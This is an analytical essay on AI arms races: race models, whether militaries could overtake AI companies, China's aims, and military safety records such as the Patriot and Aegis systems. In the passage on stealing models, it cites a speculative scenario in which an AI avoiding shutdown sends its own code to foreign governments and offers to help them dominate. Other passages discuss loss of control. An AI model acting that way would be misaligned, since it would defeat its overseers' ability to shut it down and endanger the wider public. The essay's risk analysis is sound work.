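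One of their historical examples is the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without giving proof, that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when Washington discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. The example shows how a false belief can speed up a build-up, but it is weaker evidence about safety, since a count of missiles does not show how carefully engineers built or handled them.

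Information looks more useful when rivals can respond to each other over time. In the earlier models each team makes one choice, so no team can reward its rivals' restraint or punish their cheating. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing cannot last, and both firms hold back so that safety can keep up. Between those levels either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and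 Koh suggest only tentatively that the results might apply to the United States and China.

### Safety research that invites more risk

If competition makes developers cut precautions, research that makes precautions easier to take or the technology less dangerous may help, but it can also backfire. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. At each step a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

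In one simulation with fairly low enmity, both states were cautious when each deployment of the most powerful version had more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. When the chance was below about 17 per cent, they always deployed it. Research that reduced the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each deployment safer but lead both states to deploy that version, so the total risk of disaster could rise.

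Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. They argue that major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of civilian deaths or accidental escalation, and that modest improvements might convince governments that these weapons are now safe enough. Armed forces have not held back entirely, as the Harpy shows, but the argument could still apply to weapons that choose among a wider range of targets. It stops applying once states are so hostile that they would deploy the weapons anyway, in which case safety research just makes the weapons safer.

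Gan's model suggests that when safety research becomes more productive, developers may cancel part of the benefit, but not all of it, by speeding up. In the model, three AI companies face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if they keep developing at the speed he assumes. That figure is taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real danger. Making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance to 63 per cent if the companies kept to the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

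### Falling behind

In the original model, when all competitors can see each other's capabilities, the race is most dangerous if the leaders are level. Stafford and colleagues found that a gap can be more dangerous. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and a state that has caught up can use a version of the technology it understands well. A state in between has more reason to take risks, because it would lose if it were careful but could still win if it weren't. A gap has this effect when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a reasonable chance of working. The leader may then take more risks as well, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

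There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Players did not know exactly when the game would end.

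Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the limit was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but this did not happen. Players' general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. Later analysis showed that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more often, although the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers found these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The participants were also playing for themselves, without the superiors, laws and colleagues that restrain decisions in a defence ministry.

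### How well do the assumptions fit drones and AGI?

The original model has one winner and a definite finish, which fits drones badly. Russia and Ukraine each keep fielding new versions, and neither side's latest software ends the contest. Because the basic tools are spreading, a state that loses one round can copy the winner and try again. The reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that enmity in such a contest should be fairly low, because coming second does a state little harm. This reasoning could fail if a state believed that one batch of drones would decide a war, for example over Taiwan.

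AGI fits better, because the first state to build it might gain a lasting advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite writers who think AGI could let a state dominate the world, and quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same philosophers, argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. But officials who believe the race will have a single winner will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

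A race can also be dangerous without a single winner. In Gan's model, a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with one in three if all are level, and this is enough to make the companies race. But Gan set the strength of this advantage to make them race at the speed he had assumed, so his result shows that a partial advantage could drive a race, not that it does.

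The model also assumes that each unit of precaution lowers the score by one unit. For drones, the effect depends on the precaution. Teaching a drone to tell a tank from a tractor makes it both safer and more effective, since a drone that hits a tractor wastes its warhead. But requiring a radio link so that a person can call off the attack can make a drone less effective, because the enemy can jam the link, while a drone that doesn't need one will keep working. A military could therefore take accuracy very seriously and still be tempted to remove human control.

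For AGI the trade-off is closer to what the model describes. A company has a limited number of chips, and those it uses for safety research cannot also train a stronger model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the resulting delay an "alignment tax". But the size of the trade-off is not fixed. In Gan's model, safety knowledge protects every later system too, and a company can keep gaining it while its capabilities work is paused. Some alignment work also pays for itself, since customers prefer a system that does what they intended.

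The assumption that a disaster harms everyone equally doesn't fit most drone accidents. A drone that picks the wrong target kills the people near it but doesn't harm the other side's capital. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which a developer that skips precautions risks losing only its own gains. Bearing the harm may not be enough to make a developer careful. Stafford and colleagues got the same main results when they changed their model so that the harm fell on the state that deployed the technology. Each state's desire to win was enough to make it take risks. They mention that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, when the US military was rapidly changing its aircraft.

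The runaway escalation that Scharre feared is the exception for drones, because it could harm both sides even if each system worked as designed. Loss of control over AGI fits the assumption of shared harm much better, since a system that escaped its developers could harm rivals and neutral countries as easily as the state that built it.

Lastly, only the winner can cause a disaster in the original model. But any state that fields drones can have accidents, whether or not it is ahead, and laboratories trying to catch up on AGI could build something dangerous before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too. Each state then controls a smaller share of the total risk, so it gains less from being careful. The state that is behind, which tends to take the most chances, also adds its own risk to the leader's.

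## Could a military reach advanced AI before civilian companies?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every team draws its capability from the same range, so an army is as likely to start ahead as a company. Real armed forces start far behind, because training a frontier model takes money, specialised chips, data and skilled people, and companies have far more of these than any armed force has disclosed, except for some kinds of data. A secret programme would not appear in public figures, though, and one government agency kept a major discovery to itself for more than twenty years.

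### What it takes to build a frontier model

At the start of 2026 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta told investors to expect about $500 billion of capital spending between them that year, much of it on data centres and chips. That is about half of what Congress enacted for all US defence. Some of the money pays for running search engines or for computing rented to other businesses, but even a fraction of it is far more than the Pentagon spends on frontier AI. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in July 2025. The contracts were meant to speed up the department's use of AI, and nobody expected them to pay for a new frontier model.

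The gap in chips is also wide. By mid-2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips at one site in Memphis. El Capitan, which US government scientists use to simulate nuclear weapons, was then the fastest publicly ranked supercomputer, and it has about 44,000. "We don't have the capacity," Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September 2026, as Harper reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026). He was worried about running existing models for the department's staff, and training a new one would need still more computing. Stanley said that industry was short of computing too.

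Armed forces also struggle to hire AI researchers. Most US civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A war might persuade researchers to accept a government salary, as the Second World War persuaded physicists, but few have a reason to do so now.

Armed forces have an advantage in data, because they own drone footage, radar recordings, satellite images and intercepted messages that no company can buy. This material is valuable for teaching software to recognise a tank, but it matters less for a general-purpose model, which learns mostly from text, computer code and exercises that a computer can mark. Companies can also use their own models to help build new ones. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial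 part in AI engineering, so a developer with the strongest model has the best tools for building the next one.

The Pentagon acts as though it knows it is behind civilian companies. At the start of President Trump's second term, about 80,000 of its people used generative AI. They had what James Mazol, a senior research official, called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for its staff. By September 2026, Mazol said, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later Stanley said that up to 2 million people used it each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, so these counts are rough.

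Google's Gemini was the first model on the Pentagon's AI portal. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed in August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026), while a dispute over limits on military use kept Anthropic's Claude off it. Staff may use the models with sensitive but unclassified data for tasks such as planning, logistics and filling in travel forms, and the Pentagon intends to extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. Its January 2026 AI strategy requires it to deploy new models within 30 days, yet ChatGPT arrived almost nine months after officials said it would come soon. All this makes it unlikely that the military has a hidden model that outperforms the commercial ones, although a small agency could keep a specialised system from the rest of the department.

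### When states led and when they followed

People who expect a government to lead are usually thinking of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945. It cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, which is less than a tenth of what the three technology companies planned to spend in 2026. As Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, the US government started the project, oversaw all of it, understood the science and controlled the technology afterwards. There was no civilian market for a bomb, and only a government would pay for the enormous plants that produced its fuel. Physicists also helped keep the work secret by agreeing to stop publishing on nuclear fission.

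A government can also gain a secret lead without building factories, as Britain did in public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps another that unlocks it. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, realised in 1970 that this was possible, and by 1974 his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had found practical methods. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976 without knowing about the British work, which GCHQ revealed only in 1997. GCHQ had made little use of its discovery, partly because computers were slow, while the civilian version came to protect online banking.

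In many other cases armed forces bought what civilians had invented. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the US Army bought its first aeroplane from them in 1909. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the integrated circuit at the end of the 1950s. Most of the early chips went to the Minuteman missile and the Apollo programme, but civilian demand soon grew much larger, and the armed forces became minor customers of an industry they had helped to start.

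States led the development of past technologies when civilians had no reason to pay for the work, or when a few people in a secret agency could do it with little equipment. Companies led when a large market paid for one improvement after another, and frontier AI already has such a market. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), calls frontier AI a product of the decades after the Cold War, when research budgets moved from governments to companies.

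An intelligence agency could still keep an idea secret, as GCHQ did. If its mathematicians found a much cheaper way to train models, outsiders might not hear of it for years. But the agency would need a great many chips to exploit the discovery, and large data centres are hard to hide.

A military might still reach advanced AI first by getting a company's model before other users do, stealing or copying a model, building specialised systems that civilian firms do not want to build, or taking part in a state project to build AGI.

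### Early access to a company's model

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American government networks, is part of the Pentagon, and its head also leads US Cyber Command. In 2026 the NSA gained access to a model that Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release.

Anthropic previewed the model, Mythos, in April. Because it is so good at finding software flaws, the company offered it only to vetted organisations, which were supposed to repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies then tested it on highly secure government networks. An unnamed official told Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that Mythos identified some vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA,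 had said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The official's account is more cautious, because a model that finds a weakness quickly may not be able to exploit it as quickly.

The NSA has also used Mythos against other countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, though it is unclear whether they take part in live operations. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which summarises New York Times reporting, describes NSA staff using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Officials were still testing whether the model could get into the best-protected networks.

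This puts the NSA ahead of nearly all civilian users, but not ahead of Anthropic, whose staff had the model first and can use it to build the next one. Others can also restrict the agency's access. Parts of the NSA lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Export controls on the model lasted from 12 to 30 June.

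The US government wants routine early access to advanced AI models. In early June President Trump set up a voluntary scheme in which federal agencies can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by August the NSA had a key role in the scheme and wanted access to "all" AI models, though the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. An intelligence agency could use a month of early access to repair many of its own networks or break into someone else's, but not to build a better model.

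American agencies also have better access than their allies. The European Union's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 only in September, after months of negotiation, and did not get Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI institute had tested the original Mythos but did not get the newer version, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

Early access is the most likely way for a military to get ahead, because it has already happened to some extent. For now, it means being an early user of a model that a company has built, trained and tested. If a government ordered a company to withhold a model from everyone else, the military would be ahead of every civilian except the developer's own staff, and outside researchers could not find the model's faults. The NSA's adapted version of Mythos may already be in roughly that position.

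### Stealing or copying a model

Training a frontier model is expensive, but the trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. A developer can also imitate a stronger model by training a new one on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Theft is often unnecessary, because many developers publish their weights. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, an open model from Meta, into a tool for military intelligence.

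Copiers are not far behind the leading developers. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* put the best open models less than a year behind the frontier. American experts cited in the Times reporting thought China might be six months behind or less, but several years behind in making advanced chips.

Copying a company's model can help a military catch up, but it seldom helps the military overtake the company. A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, while the company keeps improving it. To pull ahead, the military would need more chips or better researchers than the company, and if it had those, it would have less need to steal. Theft is more useful when a company keeps its best model private. A foreign military that had stolen Mythos in May would have been ahead of almost every civilian in the world, at least in finding software flaws.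 It would also have escaped the safeguards outside the model, such as Anthropic's ability to monitor how customers use it and cut off their access.

Rendall and his co-authors quote a stranger scenario from Lukas Gloor, a researcher who writes about long-term risks from AI. In it, a system trying to avoid being shut down could send its own code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. This is speculation about systems far more capable than today's, but it gives developers a reason to guard against the system itself as well as against intruders.

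Theft could let a military match the leading companies, or pass all but one of them for a while, but theft alone cannot put it ahead of the company it stole from.

### Drone swarms and other specialised systems

Militaries could lead in software for combat drone swarms, which has few civilian customers. Such software might let forty drones divide a column of tanks among themselves while an enemy jams their radios. Companies fly thousands of drones in light shows, but those drones follow paths computed in advance, while a combat swarm has to reassign targets as it loses aircraft and radio links. Armed forces fund this research, own the footage and sensor recordings that help engineers train the software, and can test it in ways that would be illegal for anyone else.

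Armed forces will almost certainly have the best drone swarms first, built by the defence companies they pay. Even so, progress has been slow, and Replicator failed to obtain software for large mixed swarms. A lead in swarms would not carry over to AGI, because software that is excellent at assigning drones to targets cannot write a legal brief or design a better version of itself.

But a specialised field does not always stay specialised. Breaking into foreign networks used to be work for intelligence agencies and criminals, and the NSA had decades of experience and expert mathematicians on staff. Now it wants help from a commercial model, Mythos, and officials there have argued that finding and fixing flaws in military systems would be much harder without it. If general-purpose models also become good at coordinating drones, armed forces may end up buying that ability from the companies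 too.

### A state-run project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known proposal for a government to take the lead, recommending "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Trump administration has since embraced the comparison. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, and Tooze notes that the White House has linked its Genesis initiative on AI to the original project. None of this has given the armed forces a laboratory that trains frontier models.

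A government could afford its own advanced AI project if it were frightened enough. Tooze cites an estimate from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion in 1990s dollars on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. That averages roughly $200 billion a year in today's money, about what Amazon planned to invest in 2026. But money would not be enough, because a new government laboratory would have to get chips that companies have already ordered and hire away the companies' researchers.

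A government could get advanced AI faster by taking over the leading companies than by trying to overtake them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026, Ackerman called for such a takeover because he thinks AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. His aim is public control, and he does not argue that the army would build better models. But nationalisation would immediately give the state the leading models. Whether it kept its lead would depend on how many researchers stayed and whether Congress replaced the investors' money.

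Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for an American sprint to superintelligence in a series of essays in June 2024. He expected the government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He feared that if China reached superintelligence first, a permanent dictatorship could follow. He also thought a healthy American lead would help safety because the United States could use part of it for alignment work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate from strength and set up an international safety regime.

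The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a March 2026 debate in which Harvard students assigned to defend current US policy argued that falling behind technologically was the greatest danger and that moving first was the best deterrent. But they wanted private firms to do the work, and said American companies would outpace China as American industry had outpaced the Soviet Union. The other team replied that a technological lead does not automatically become a military one, and that the strategy might do too little to steer companies towards what the armed forces need. Stanley agrees with the first team. He said in September that the US technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead, and that the Pentagon wanted to "harness" its commercial dominance. He also called proposals to slow AI development "unilateral disarmament".

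### Is China racing to AGI?

The case for an American sprint depends heavily on China, where the government encourages companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces under a policy called military-civil fusion. A 2017 law also requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese company would find it hard to publicly refuse the army, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

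The policy is less effective than it sounds. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai found in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that officials were still struggling to put it into practice. It also does not make the army a leading developer, because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build China's strongest models. The Chinese military would therefore most likely get ahead through early access, as the NSA did, but with fewer legal obstacles.

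Rendall and his co-authors see little sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. It has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and it does not talk publicly as if it were racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI policy, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies have used that story in their lobbying, and they benefit when Washington believes it. Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, and it would be odd for Beijing to allow this if it regarded the models as a decisive weapon.

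The Chinese government's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, is mainly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services, which fits a contest over adoption better than a race to AGI. There is some evidence of a race. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence, but he was describing a company's ambition.

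We cannot rule out a secret programme from China's public behaviour, as GCHQ's example shows, but a secret AGI project would need chips that China is short of. Most likely, Chinese companies want AGI but the state has not organised a race for it. That could change quickly, since China's companies are only months behind.

Americans have misjudged a rival's effort before. They began the Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By 1942, the German army had given up on building one in time for the war. Allied investigators learned this in late 1944, and the project continued.

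### Three dangers in racing

In October 2026, Rendall and his co-authors published a reply to the case for racing. They warn that the United States could be overtaken, that the race could start a war, and that people could lose control of AI altogether.

The first danger of a race is that it has at most one winner, which might not be the United States. This is a reason not to race only if China is not yet racing, because an American sprint might then create the competitor it was meant to beat. If China were going to race anyway, holding back would make it easier for China to win.

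War could start in several ways. Governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time. The Soviet Union set a precedent for automating such decisions with its "dead hand" system, which was designed to launch missiles if the country's leaders had been killed. AI systems are also hard to count, so both sides in a crisis might believe they would win. A state that thought its rival was about to build superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres first. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which is already a likely place for a war to start.

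Rendall and his co-authors give good reasons to doubt that anyone would launch a preventive war soon. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The danger would grow if it became obvious that one side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

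Rendall and his co-authors consider loss of control the worst of the three dangers. As in the formal models, racers have a reason to cut safety work. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and cooperation between the two countries harder. If several states are racing, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind. The severity of this danger depends on how difficult alignment is, which nobody knows. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

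They also disagree with Aschenbrenner most directly on this point. His plan works only if the leading country gives up part of its lead to make AI safe, and they doubt that the Trump administration would. It has promised "global AI dominance" and, in their view, shown little concern for alignment. That is a little harsh, given the White House's instruction to field controllable systems, but giving up a lead would be a much greater sacrifice. The plan also assumes that China would not attack before America finished and would then accept American terms. And a government with a monopoly on superintelligence could use it against its own citizens, so an American victory would not remove the danger of a permanent dictatorship.

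Most of these objections apply to companies too. A race between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also leaves less time for alignment. A single government project might be safer in some respects, because it would end the competition between American companies and might be harder to steal from. But it would be harder for outsiders to check, and foreign governments would be more likely to treat it as a weapon.

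Only one of the four routes, a state-run project, could put a military ahead of every company in building general-purpose AI. Such a project is unlikely in the next few years unless a war or a serious AI accident changes what Congress and the companies will accept. The Pentagon wants to buy from the leading companies, and it lacks the chips and researchers to replace them.

Outsiders would probably notice the start of such a project, because governments would buy chips in enormous quantities and well-known researchers would stop publishing. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, saw that American and British journals no longer printed papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that someone was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

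## Why would a military neglect AI safety, and why might it not?

If a military got the most capable AI first, through early access to a company's model or through a state project, its officers might take less care than the company's engineers to keep the system under control. Armed forces are under pressure to rush, but commanders also have strong reasons to want weapons they can control. How much those reasons improve safety depends on whether anyone can see the system going wrong.

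### Pressures on a military buyer

In war, delay can lead to deaths. An aviation regulator can ground a new airliner for a year while passengers fly on older ones. But an army that spends a year testing a new defence against drones may lose soldiers whom the defence would have protected, so waiting is not clearly safer.

Officers are also used to accidents. Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020. That is about 330 a year in a force of well over a million, which is weak evidence of recklessness but does indicate what officers regard as normal. Scharre added that institutions may persuade themselves that a risk is smaller than it is, which is one explanation for the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger.

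Secrecy keeps out people who might object. Outside researchers can publish the faults they find in a commercial chatbot, and others can repeat their tests, but nobody outside a classified programme can do either. Official inquiries only partly make up for this, because the officers who staff them tend to avoid blaming senior procurement officials, according to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. One of his cases is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the disaster refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system.

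An enemy also tries to make the system fail. Camouflage, decoys and jamming change as the enemy learns, so success on a test range is a poor guide to success in combat. Tests of Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system, imitated combat poorly because threats came from a predictable area and crews could tell a test was about to start when other aircraft left the range.

### Would leaders risk everyone to avoid defeat?

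These pressures might lead a military to accept accidents that harm its own people and bystanders. Some researchers have argued that leaders might even knowingly accept a danger to the whole world.

An early version of this argument appears in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009), which asked how far the history of nuclear weapons could guide AI policy. Some writers wanted regulation to slow AI down, and others replied that competition between countries would make regulation fail. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) reasoned that the winner of a race gets most of the benefit while an accident threatens everyone, an argument that *Racing to the Precipice* later formalised. They expected "the powers with the most optimistic estimates or cavalier attitudes" to take the lead.

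Shulman and Armstrong were worried about an intelligence explosion, not drones. In such an explosion, AI systems would design their own successors so quickly that a lead of a few months would become a lead of many technological generations.

They also admitted that we can't know from history what leaders would do. Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations made this look extremely improbable, so nobody had to decide whether to accept a serious risk to the world in order to get the bomb.

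*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. Military leaders might believe that making weapons more autonomous carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, but that holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Because people at war often think they are fighting for survival, the leaders might accept the 10 per cent risk.

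Whether going ahead is worth the risk depends on how bad a leader thinks extinction would be. Suppose a leader values victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and expects to lose by holding back and to win by going ahead unless the AI escapes. Going ahead is the better gamble only if the leader rates extinction above about −8.9, which means less than nine times as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. If holding back meant only a 50 per cent chance of defeat, that limit would be −4. A leader who cared about future generations, or even about the enemy's civilians, might well rate extinction far lower than either figure.

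The 99 per cent is also hard to justify between countries with nuclear weapons, unless one of them is about to have an intelligence explosion. But leaders can believe such a figure without good evidence, and they have taken large shared risks before. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". He blockaded Cuba anyway, though he also made a secret concession over American missiles in Turkey to end the crisis.

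### Why a commander wants control

Commanders do not want weapons that hit friendly troops or ignore orders to stop. Armed forces often demand equipment that can survive more heat, dust and rough handling than commercial products can, even if that makes it heavier or harder to use. Some units also have excellent safety records with dangerous technology. Researchers who study what they call high-reliability organisations often cite the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines, where crews learn from small failures and senior officers defer to experienced operators.

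There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. As Ding notes, many of the operations these researchers studied were not combat, so safety did not conflict with the mission. Soviet and Russian submarines have also had a much higher accident rate than American ones, so good safety practice depends on the particular institution rather than the nature of the work.

Slow procurement is a weaker defence. The F-35 programme was slow overall, yet the aircraft still went into production too early. Ding argues that the traditional way of buying software can itself cause accidents, because the contractor agrees a specification, builds the software and shows it to users near the end, when major changes cost too much.

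RCA developed Aegis in this way. In the 1970s one of its engineers, Matt Jaffe, who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued unsuccessfully for a display that would show how quickly an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators instead had to work this out themselves by comparing altitude readings taken at different times, sometimes in combat. On the day of the shootdown, the system had the correct altitude and the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Investigators at the time mostly blamed human error and stress.

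Ding's contrasting case is software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that was used to working closely with operators and updating its products often. He argues that these habits reduced the risks during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. So moving fast need not be more dangerous if soldiers can report faults while engineers can still fix them.

### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, is a test case for both arguments. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is "on the loop".

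John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the logic for its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot had to work much lower, where far more aircraft could confuse it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. It also found that operators had learned to trust the software.

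On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing, but the software stayed in automatic mode. About a week later, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer told the crews to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, but with the software still in automatic mode, the order made the first available launcher fire. There was no enemy missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot was killed.

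The Army had several warnings before the shootdowns. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of this kind of automation, and he urged officers to be careful with the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". The electronic system for telling friend from foe had also performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, said tests had revealed identification problems as early as the beginning of the 1990s.

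Still, the Patriot was automated for a reason. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to manage every step, and none of the nine that Patriots engaged caused damage or killed anyone. Once the failures were obvious, the Air Force quickly barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission. The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught operators to question the software. But Hawley complained in 2017 that the Army had still not substantially lengthened operators' training. He had concluded that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in effect fully automated.

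Rivalry does little to explain this case. Iraq was much weaker than the United States, and Hawley blames the Army's complacency after the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. If he is right, a military can neglect safety without being in a race, so slowing a race would not be enough to prevent neglect.

### What nuclear weapons say about military safety

There has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, although the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. This is probably the best evidence that armed forces can manage an extremely dangerous technology. The political scientist Scott Sagan spent years studying declassified archives to find out how close they had come to failing.

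Sagan, in *The limits of safety*, describes lost bombers carrying nuclear weapons into the area covered by Soviet warning systems, and officers tampering with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. Crashes of bombers with nuclear weapons aboard disappeared from the official histories. In a conference paper of the same name, *Limits of safety*, he gave three reasons why safety has limits in such organisations:

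- Extra safety devices make a complex system more complicated, and may all fail for the same hidden reason.
- The parts of the system are so closely linked that one failure quickly causes others.
- People protect their own interests, which makes it harder to learn from accidents.

How reassuring the record is depends on what stopped each near-accident. In 1980 a technician dropped a socket at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and it punctured a fuel tank. The missile later exploded and killed an airman, but its warhead did not detonate. That was a success for the engineers who designed the warhead, but the accident also supports Sagan's point. In *On the Brink*, his American Scholar review of a book about the accident, he doubted that "normal fallible human beings, working in normal imperfect organizations" could run an infallible arsenal.

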